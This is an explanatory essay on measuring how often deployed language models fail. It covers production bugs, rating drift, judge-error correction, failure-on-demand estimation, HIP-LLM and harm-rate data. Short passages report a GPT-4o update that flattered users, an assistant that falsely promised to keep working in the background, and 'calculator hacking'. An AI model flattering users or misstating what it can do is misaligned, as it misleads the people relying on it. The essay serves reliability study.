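On August 25 and 26, Anthropic introduced two more bugs on servers that use Google's TPU chips. One occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should have been rare, so a question in English might get an answer containing a Thai word, or a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. The other triggered a hidden compiler bug that sometimes made the software drop the most likely next piece of text. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31,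 those servers received 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. It stopped the corrupted output on September 2, after eight days, and corrected the routing logic on September 4, thirty days after the error began. Further complaints led it to undo the compiler-related change for another model, Opus 3, on September 12. The public notice, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), stayed open until September 17.

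Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't see the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. The compiler bug came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change because the three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms.

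The number of wrong answers is still unknown. The 0.8% and 16% figures are the shares of requests that were misrouted, and Anthropic did not say how many of those got a bad reply. It gave no percentages for the other two bugs. This may be because engineers who know what to look for can count misrouted requests from logs of which server handled each one, but nothing in a log marks a reply as corrupted.

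The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of degraded replies while most got none. If each request had instead had an independent 0.8% risk, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after about 45 requests.

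### Claude Code and Codex

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026, again with three overlapping causes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4 to reduce long waits, and reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it instructed the model to keep its text short, and it withdrew the instruction four days later, after a wider set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

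The complaints again looked like ordinary variation at first, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Employees were not using quite the same product as customers. An internal experiment made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the software displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints in Fortune on April 14, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

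It is debatable whether the lower reasoning effort was a failure. In Anthropic's tests it made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, but users turned out to prefer the slower setting. Avižienis and colleagues called this kind of failure subjective and disputable.

Complaints can also rise without a large fault behind them. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated public reports that Codex had got worse, although staff use and the main product metrics showed no sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause but several small ones, including a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

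### Complaints and ratings

Complaints come only from people who notice a problem. A customer who believes the wrong refund deadline has no reason to press the thumbs-down button until the refund is refused. People who notice a problem may not bother to report it, so the number of complaints depends on how annoying a failure is and how easy it is to report.

People's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. It kept only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes in which people called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose even among votes from the same network address and with controls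 for the language, content and difficulty of the questions. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend. The most likely explanation is that people expected more as newer models improved.

An operator who only counted bad ratings would therefore have thought an unchanged product was getting worse. The same study suggests having people rate some frozen models over the same period and subtracting the trend in those ratings. Doing this with other models' votes reduced the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

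Ratings can also be too favorable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that such ratings can favor agreeable answers. Before the launch, the evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and began to withdraw it within days.

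### Task outcomes, experts and model judges

Some tasks leave evidence of failure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a team reverts code that an agent wrote, or a customer reopens a ticket that the assistant had closed. These events are easy to count, but the counts miss some failures, since a customer who gives up leaves the ticket closed and code with a hidden bug looks successful until somebody finds the bug. The counts can also overstate failures, because teams sometimes revert good code when their plans change.

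The Codex team used a less direct measure, the share of users who kept using the product from hour to hour. Tibo describes models that related this share to software version, hardware, time of day and other features of the requests. These models and direct tests suggested that performance was slightly worse on some older hardware, which the team removed. This kind of method can compare groups of requests but can't identify which answers were wrong.

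Expert review of a random sample does not depend on users complaining, so it also covers conversations in which the user was satisfied or simply left. However, it is slow and expensive, and experts can disagree about what was acceptable. They also cannot always see what happened after the user acted on an answer. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms. The macro deleted entire rows, but the mistake became clear only when the user returned to say that the data was gone. A reviewer who read the conversation before that message could easily have judged the answer acceptable.

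Models can read far more conversations than experts can. Sheahan describes how OpenAI used models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and then determine whether ChatGPT had caused it. In one, a user waited for hours because the assistant had promised to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it could not do. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's written rules for its models. However, searching for worsening mood will tend to miss users who happily accept a wrong answer.

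More capable judges agreed better with human experts in OpenAI's tests. The tests contained more bad behavior than real traffic does, so a judge would raise more false alarms per real problem in operation. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks, a problem covered in a later section.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an operator knows how often a judge is wrong, it can correct the measured rate. Suppose a judge flags 5% of answers as failures. Experts have labelled a separate set of answers, and on that set the judge catches 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of good answers (its specificity). If θ is the true failure rate, the flags consist of caught failures and false alarms:

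0.05 = 0.80 × θ + 0.03 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

In general, the failure rate is (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and it also applies to medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for model judges but counts a correct answer as the positive case, so its sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates directly.

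In 10,000 answers, this judge would catch about 208 of 260 failures and wrongly flag about 292 good answers. More than half of its flags would be false alarms, because good answers are so much more common than failures. For the same reason, the corrected rate depends heavily on the exact specificity:

| Judge catches | Passes 96% of good answers | Passes 97% | Passes 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of failures | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
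| 80% of failures | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 90% of failures | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

Changing the judge's specificity by one percentage point in either direction changes the estimate by about half, while changing its sensitivity by ten points has a much smaller effect. If the judge passed only 95% of good answers, false alarms would account for all of the flags and the estimate would be zero.

### When the error rates are uncertain

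The operator only has estimates of the judge's error rates, from a limited number of labelled answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With *p* for the share flagged among *n* answers, *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of labelled failures and good answers, it becomes

variance of θ ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

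Suppose the judge has read 100,000 answers, and experts have labelled 100 failures and 500 good answers. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.7% to 4.5%. Nearly all of its width comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity, so having the judge read more traffic would barely narrow it. Without the correction, the same 100,000 answers would give a much narrower interval, 4.9% to 5.1%, that excludes the true rate of 2.6%. Zhao warns of this kind of false precision.

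Real calibration sets can be smaller than the one in this example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pieces of peer review were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If a judge with that range of specificity flagged 5% of answers, the true failure rate could still be zero. The study accounted for this uncertainty by resampling. It drew new values for the judge's error rates and a new sample of papers 10,000 times, recalculated the result each time and reported the middle 95% of the results.

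An operator might do better to use the expert labels without the judge, since the labels are the expensive part. Experts would have to review about 3,850 random answers to find 100 failures at a rate of 2.6%. Those reviews alone would give the failure rate with a margin of 0.5 points either way. Using them to correct the judge would give a margin of about 0.7 points, even if the judge scored unlimited traffic.

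Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is more precise than human review. This is most likely when failures and successes are about equally common. When failures are rare, the judge has to be very accurate. On Chatbot Arena data, none of the seven judges they tested beat human review of the same number of answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. So for a service that seldom fails, the main advantage of a judge is that it can keep evaluating new traffic every day without new labels.

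The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose an update makes the assistant's good answers longer, and the judge now passes 96% of them instead of 97%. The true failure rate is still 2.6%, but the old correction would put it at 3.9%, and the operator might undo a harmless update. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. The sum of one judge's sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and only 0.09 on another's, where 0 would mean that its verdicts carried no information. In one comparison, using a single calibration for both models gave a confident result in favor of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before trusting a shared correction, which gives up part of the saving.

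### Learning from conversations that engineers can't freely read

Privacy limits affect all of these methods, because a person or a program has to read the conversations. Operators can get around these limits by asking users to submit the conversations that went wrong. The Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that had served it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Such reports help engineers find faults, but they have the same bias as other complaints.

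Another way is to remove identifying details, have models read the conversations, and report only totals. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allowed their data to be used to improve the models, and most of their experiments also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, the API and anything with a file attached. The results therefore describe only part of consumer chat, and may not hold for companies that build their own products on the same models.

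To predict how a new model will behave after release, the method takes a real conversation up to a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and has a judge check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same judge checks the model's real replies. Because the messages come from ordinary use, the test is much closer to operational testing than a set of deliberately difficult prompts is.

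Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the team compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had previously caused trouble. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average, across all 20 kinds of behavior, than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved.

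A good match between prediction and outcome also doesn't show that the judge was right, because the same judge produced both figures. At such low rates, false alarms matter even more than in the earlier example. A judge that wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies, nearly three times the highest figure for calculator hacking. The researchers say they validated their judges but that the judges may be imperfect.

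People outside the companies usually can't do this kind of work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the conversations are private and the companies generally cannot share them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats. The predictions were weaker but still informative.

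## What does past use say about the next user's risk of failure?

An operator can use labelled conversations to calculate a failure rate for the users it has already served. The next user's risk may differ because it depends on what that user asks, how they word it and what they consider a failure.

### From labels to a probability

For software that always responds to the same demand in the same way, Zhao writes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as a sum over all possible demands:

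PFD = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

*P*(*x*) is the probability of demand *x* in the operational profile, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on that demand and 0 if it doesn't. Zhao takes the term from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, where it covers only dangerous failures. The same sum can be used for wrong refund deadlines or any other kind of failure, as long as the assessor says which kind it covers.

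A language model's output varies at random, so *F*(*x*) has to become a probability between 0 and 1. If *q*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails when it meets demand *x*, then

PFD = Σ *P*(*x*) × *q*(*x*)

For an imaginary support assistant, with demands grouped into four kinds, the sum might look like this:

| Kind of conversation | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
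| Order status | 60% | 0.5% | 0.30% |
| Refunds | 30% | 2% | 0.60% |
| Warranties | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Everything else | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All conversations | 100% | | 1.55% |

Refunds contribute most to the total, although the assistant fails more often on warranties and on unusual requests.

The operator can estimate the overall PFD without knowing how often each kind of conversation occurs or fails. A random sample from the logs contains each kind about as often as it occurs in use, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the PFD. Zhao lists the conditions for this: the demands are independent draws from one profile, the configuration stays fixed, the system resets between demands, and the oracle is accurate. The estimate then applies to future users who resemble the past ones as a group. To estimate the PFD for other users, the operator needs the figures for each kind of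 conversation.

### Error bars

The estimate's likely error depends on the sample size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. If a share *p* of *n* independent demands fail, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*. If 31 of 2,000 sampled conversations fail, the estimate is 1.55% and the interval runs from about 1.0% to 2.1%. This approximation is unreliable when there are very few failures, and the next section covers samples with no failures.

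Miller separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others, from the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Running each question several times reduces only the second. In Miller's example, where every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally common, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers to each of 200 questions then give as precise an estimate as one answer to each of 500 questions, and a much less precise estimate than one answer to each of 2,000. An operator with a fixed labelling budget therefore gets a more precise estimate by sampling new conversations than by replaying old ones.

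Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely answer, unless the service runs that way, because this can change the quantity being measured. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions correctly 67% of the time on average at its normal setting, and 75% of the time when it always picks the more likely answer. Testers who used the second setting would report a 25% failure rate when users experience 33%.

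The simple formula also fails when questions come in related groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and on Anthropic's models the correct standard error was three times the simple one. (Field data have similar groups, and a later section covers their effect.)

Comparisons between models also need large samples. In another of Miller's examples, a tester needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, even though both models answer the same questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library that implements such methods, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

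### A hundred tasks in a row

People who use an assistant every day may care more about getting through a month without a failure than about the next task. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *N* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.01 and *N* = 100, that chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, *p* must be about 0.1%.

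Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, argue that a language model's reliability should mean the probability that it completes a given number of tasks without failure in a specified environment. This adapts the definition in software standards, which uses a specified length of time instead of a number of tasks. The usual failure rate covers the special case of a single task.

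The calculation can go wrong if *p* is an average over users with different failure rates. Suppose half of an assistant's users have a failure rate of 0.2% and the other half 1.8%. The average is 1%, which implies a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. But the chance is 82% for users in the first group and 16% for users in the second, so about 49% of all users would complete 100 tasks without a failure.

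### One model, two users

The two GPT-4o reading scores mentioned earlier come from tests by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. The model got 90.9% right on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. For a user whose questions are 80% like BoolQ and 20% like RACE-H, the failure rate is

0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 44.8% ≈ 16%

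With the opposite mix, it is

0.2 × 9.1% + 0.8 × 44.8% ≈ 38%

Over ten independent tasks, the first user has about a 17% chance of seeing no failures, and the second has less than 1%.

The mix matters less for a model whose scores are closer together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, so the same two users would have failure rates of about 11% and 15%.

GPT-4o's score of 55.2% on RACE-H is doubtful. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0%, and the paper's text ranks GPT-4o second of the four models on that test, although 55.2% is the lowest of the four scores in its table. The reweighting arithmetic is the same whether or not the score is right, but the example is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o reads.

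An operator can do the same calculation with field data. Suppose a second company wants to use the support assistant from the first table, and half of its customers' conversations are about warranties. The operator could keep the failure rates in the table and replace the shares of use with the new company's. This assumes that warranty conversations are as difficult at the new company as at the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this kind of assumption is much riskier for software than for mechanical systems. A bridge that carries one load safely will usually carry a slightly different one, but digital systems behave less smoothly, so failure-free operation in one context usually can't support a claim about even a similar one.

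### Why counting bugs does not help

Edward Adams's study of faults in nine IBM products, mentioned earlier, shows the effect of ignoring how often users trigger each fault. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce his data by class and calculate each class's share of the failures that users see.

| Average time between failures from one fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
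|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. A team that fixed every fault in the two rarest classes would remove most of the bugs, but its users would hardly notice. The pattern was stable across products, with the "5,000-year" faults making up 31% to 34% of the total in each.

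Cobb and Mills conclude that tests drawn from expected use are about 21 times as effective at making failures rarer as tests designed to cover every path through a program. The exact ratio is open to argument, because they were promoting a development method that relied on use-based testing and because their figure assumes that path-covering tests find faults in each class in proportion to the number of faults in that class. But the imbalance in the table comes from IBM's own failure reports.

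A 5,000-year fault will turn up about once a year among 5,000 customers who run the software all the time. The developer of a popular assistant may therefore have a long list of real faults that almost none of its users will ever encounter. The Codex team sorted through more than 100 user reports a day, but no one could tell from the number it closed how much safer the next session had become.

### HIP-LLM

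Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a method called HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for hierarchical imprecise probability. It uses test results and usage weights to bound the chance of completing *N* tasks without a failure.

1. The assessor divides tasks into domains and subdomains. The experiments used two domains: coding, split into basic Python and data science, and reasoning, split into the two reading tests above.
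2. The model attempts tasks from each subdomain, each in a fresh session, and the assessor counts the successes.
3. The method estimates a success rate for each subdomain. It uses results from other subdomains in the same domain, but none from other domains.
4. It averages these rates using the usage weights, first within each domain and then across domains, and raises the average to the power *N*.
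5. It repeats the calculation for many different prior beliefs and reports the lowest and highest results.

The third step helps when a subdomain has little data. Each domain has a typical success rate, μ, and a strength, ν, which is how many tasks' worth of evidence the typical rate counts for. For given values of μ and ν, a subdomain with *k* successes in *m* tasks gets the estimate (*k* + μν) ÷ (*m* + ν). Suppose μ is 85% and ν is 50. If the model succeeds at all ten tasks in a small subdomain, the estimate is 87.5% rather than 100%. If it succeeds at 950 of 1,000 tasks in a larger one, the estimate is 94.5%, so the typical rate has hardly any effect. HIP-LLM infers μ and ν from the data rather than fixing them in advance.

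The fifth step deals with a common objection to Bayesian statistics, that the answer depends on what the assessor believed before seeing the data. HIP-LLM accepts a range of such beliefs. As a simpler example with a single failure rate, suppose 3 of 10 conversations fail, and the assessor represents earlier beliefs by adding one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes. The estimated failure rate can then be anywhere from 29% to 43%. If 300 of 1,000 conversations fail, the same beliefs give a range of 30.0% to 30.2%. A wide range shows that there are too few data to outweigh the earlier beliefs.

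Such beliefs are difficult to express in numbers. In the paper's example, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. The paper translates this into ranges for two parameters, 8 to 18 for *a* and 2 to 4 for *b*, where the expected rate is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). But those ranges also allow *a* = 8 with *b* = 4, which gives an expected rate of 67%, so the method would include a belief the assessor does not hold.

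HIP-LLM assumes that task outcomes are independent given the success rates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider this reasonable when every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, and they exclude agents and long conversations that carry information between tasks. To test the effect of memory, they asked 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session and then raised the assumed BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.5%. The bounds moved smoothly, but this only shows how they respond to a change in the average rate, not to failures that come in groups.

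There is little evidence that HIP-LLM improves on simpler methods. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 tasks per subdomain, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had the correct usage weights. A basic method that treated each subdomain separately gave 57.8%. With weights based on dataset sizes instead, HIP-LLM gave 57.1% to 57.5% and the basic method gave 57.3%. The correct weights helped both methods by a similar amount, so HIP-LLM mainly added a range showing how much the prior mattered. In a second simulation with ten times the data, two of its reported ranges for the median lie entirely below the 90% intervals that should contain them, which is impossible, so at least some of the published numbers are wrong.

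### How HIP-LLM compares with earlier methods

HIP-LLM's layered structure comes from *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The table follows the comparison of the three methods by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues.

| | Miller | Luettgau and colleagues (HiBayES) | Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (HIP-LLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
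| Quantity estimated | Failure rate per task | Failure rate per task | Chance of *N* tasks without a failure |
| Operational profile | Assumes the test data represent it | Assumes the test data represent it | Explicit usage weights |
| Related tasks | Adjusts the error bar | Shares information between groups | Shares information between groups |
| Prior beliefs | None | One uninformative prior | A range of priors |
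| Result | Confidence interval | One probability distribution | Upper and lower bounds on a distribution |

Miller's method is the easiest to use and is enough for a large random sample of an operator's own traffic, which already reflects the profile. The layered methods are more useful when the data are unevenly spread over many kinds of task. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up to HiBayES, found that methods that ignored the layers gave biased estimates and could show nonexistent differences between models. On a benchmark for agents, the layered Bayesian models gave the most stable results. One alternative, which resamples whole groups of results, was four times as sensitive to the amount of data when estimating the effect of reasoning.

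HIP-LLM's explicit weights are an advantage only if someone has measured them. In the main experiments, the weights came from the sizes of the benchmark datasets, which gave reasoning 85% of use and coding 15%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say these weights are stand-ins and do not describe anyone's actual use.

### Different wordings of the same request

Because a model may handle two wordings of the same request differently, Zhao, a co-author of HIP-LLM, adds a second distribution to the formula, *K*(*x* | *d*), which gives the probability that a member of a particular user group will express demand *d* as the exact input *x*. If *P*(*d*) is the probability of the demand itself, the PFD becomes

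PFD = Σ *P*(*d*) × [Σ *K*(*x* | *d*) × *q*(*x*)]

The part in brackets is the failure rate for one demand, averaged over the ways this group expresses it. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of refund requests typed as a short question and on 11% of those pasted as a long chain of emails. If 5% of a company's customers paste emails, the failure rate for refund requests is 1.5%. At another company, where half the customers do, it is 6%. The rates differ even though customers of both companies want refunds equally often. A tester who tried only the short question would report 1% for both.

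Random samples of real conversations already include the variation in how users word their requests, and Zhao warns against adding it a second time. Testers who write their own prompts must show that each rewording leaves the acceptable answers unchanged and find out how often users write that way. Text-similarity software can't establish either point. If the frequencies are unknown, Zhao suggests calculating the result for a range of plausible frequencies and using the least favorable result.

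Users also differ in what they need. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues on three older model families, in which versions trained to follow instructions were more often correct but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Suppose an assistant answers 85% of questions correctly, declines 10% and gets 5% wrong. Its failure rate is 5% for a user who is willing to look elsewhere after a refusal, and 15% for one who needs an answer.

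### A claim about billing disputes

Zhao gives an example of a properly stated claim. A company's assistant answers billing questions using policy documents and a summary of the customer's account, but cannot change the account. The company will accept a particular version for billing disputes only if it is 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Serious failures include giving materially incorrect advice, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the dispute is settled. The claim covers a stated group of customers for a stated period, because an update can make the evidence out of date.

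In the example, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company does not accept the assistant. The evidence is insufficient, but it doesn't show that the assistant is too unreliable. Zhao doesn't give a sample size, but 12 serious failures in 667 independent, correctly judged conversations would produce these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the bound just below 2.5%. Mistakes by the oracle or dependence between conversations would raise that number.

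All the figures in this example are invented, and Zhao presents the approach as a research program. Nobody has yet validated it from start to finish. Validating it would require estimating the profile, the wordings and the judge's errors for one group of users, predicting that group's failure rate, and comparing the prediction with what happened next. This would have to be repeated often enough to learn whether 95% bounds hold 95% of the time. HIP-LLM hasn't passed such a test either, as its experiments used benchmarks and simulated data. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's simulated deployments, described in the previous section, which predicted the direction of most large changes well but the rates poorly. Those predictions were for consumer traffic as a whole, not for separate groups of users.

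Some groups may never produce enough data for a precise estimate, and privacy rules may keep operators from studying others. In those cases, Zhao proposes reporting a cautious bound or saying that the evidence does not support the claim.

### When a benchmark counts as evidence

A company that hasn't launched its assistant has no field data, so it may have to rely on public benchmarks. Many benchmarks have known answers, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging real conversations. Testers can run every task in a fresh session, as the simple formulas require, and anyone can repeat the test.

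Zhao accepts benchmark results as evidence of reliability only if the benchmark's definition of failure matches the user's, the link between its tasks and the operational profile is justified, and the analysis states its uncertainty. A publisher whose software answers high-school reading questions could reasonably use RACE-H, but a bank could not use it to predict how well an assistant will handle billing disputes.

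Past failure rates can sometimes limit the range of a new user's risk even when that user's exact profile is unknown. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average of the failure rates for each category of question, weighted by how often the user asks each, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 10% of BoolQ questions and 16% of RACE-H questions, so any user whose questions resemble some mixture of the two should expect a failure rate between 10% and 16%. For GPT-4o, the range is 9% to 45%, which is too wide to be of much use. These limits hold only if the categories cover everything the user will ask and the test questions in each are typical of the user's own.

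An error bar on a benchmark score doesn't show whether these assumptions hold. For a score of 55.2% on RACE-H's 3,498 questions, Miller's simple formula gives a margin of about 1.6 points either way, but moving from one of the two imaginary GPT-4o users to the other changes the failure rate by 21 points. The margin accounts for chance in which questions the test's designers drew from their hypothetical population, and real users may draw from a different one. The benchmark's questions may also have been in a model's training data, in which case the model will do better on them than on new questions of the same kind.

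The company can test the link soon after launch by having experts review a random sample of conversations. If the benchmark predicted a failure rate of 2% and the experts find failures in 50 of 1,000 conversations, sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The benchmark is probably missing something that these customers do, and the company can look for it in the failed conversations.

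## Can field data show that a system is safe?

A review of 1,000 conversations can reveal that a support assistant often gives the wrong refund deadline. But it will probably miss a serious harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, because the sample has only about a 1% chance of including one. Many harms also happen outside the system. If the assistant tells a customer to charge a swollen phone battery overnight, the log may end with the customer's thanks. Any fire would start hours later, and the fire service's report is unlikely to mention the assistant.

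To calculate a harm rate, an assessor needs a definition of harm, a count of the events that meet it, and the exposure, which is the amount of use in which those events could have occurred. The assessor also needs reason to believe that the system made the harm more likely. An error rate doesn't require this causal link, because if the system gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, that is an error whatever the customer does next.

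### Incident databases and required reports

None of the usual sources of data on harm supplies all four.

| Source | Definition of harm | Count | Exposure | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Broad, chosen by editors | Cases that become public | None | Whatever the press or a lawsuit alleges |
| Legally required reports | Set by law | Cases the company learns about | Usually none | The company's own judgement |
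| Providers' prevalence estimates | Usually a warning sign, not a harm | Estimated with a detector | Users or messages | None |

Public databases rely heavily on news reports, so their counts rise when journalists become more interested in a subject, such as deaths that families have connected with chatbots. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 that linked long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o. Digital Trends adds that these links alone don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths.

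Even if investigators knew the number of users, they could not calculate a harm rate from these cases. About 10 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, 100,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have used a chatbot in their last weeks. Chance alone would move the total by several hundred from year to year, so a service could cause or prevent dozens of deaths without a visible change. Investigators have to read the conversations in individual cases or compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

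Such comparisons are difficult because people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how little anyone outside the companies knows about who these users are. In one panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental-health advice, as had 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. Some may have started by asking for help with homework or emails and later raised personal subjects.

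Legally required reports use a clearer definition of an incident. The European Union's AI Act, for example, counts a death or serious damage to someone's health as a serious incident. But a company can report only the incidents it knows about, and calculating a rate still requires knowing how much people use the system. Road-safety officials can divide deaths by the distance people drive, which they estimate independently of the carmakers. Usually only the provider of a language-model service knows how much people use it.

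### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Providers can supply exposure data themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often users showed signs of three kinds of trouble, and how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that broke the company's guidelines for such conversations.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in non-compliant replies |
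|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

A small percentage of a large user base is still many people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had not changed, it would amount to about 1.5 million people a week.

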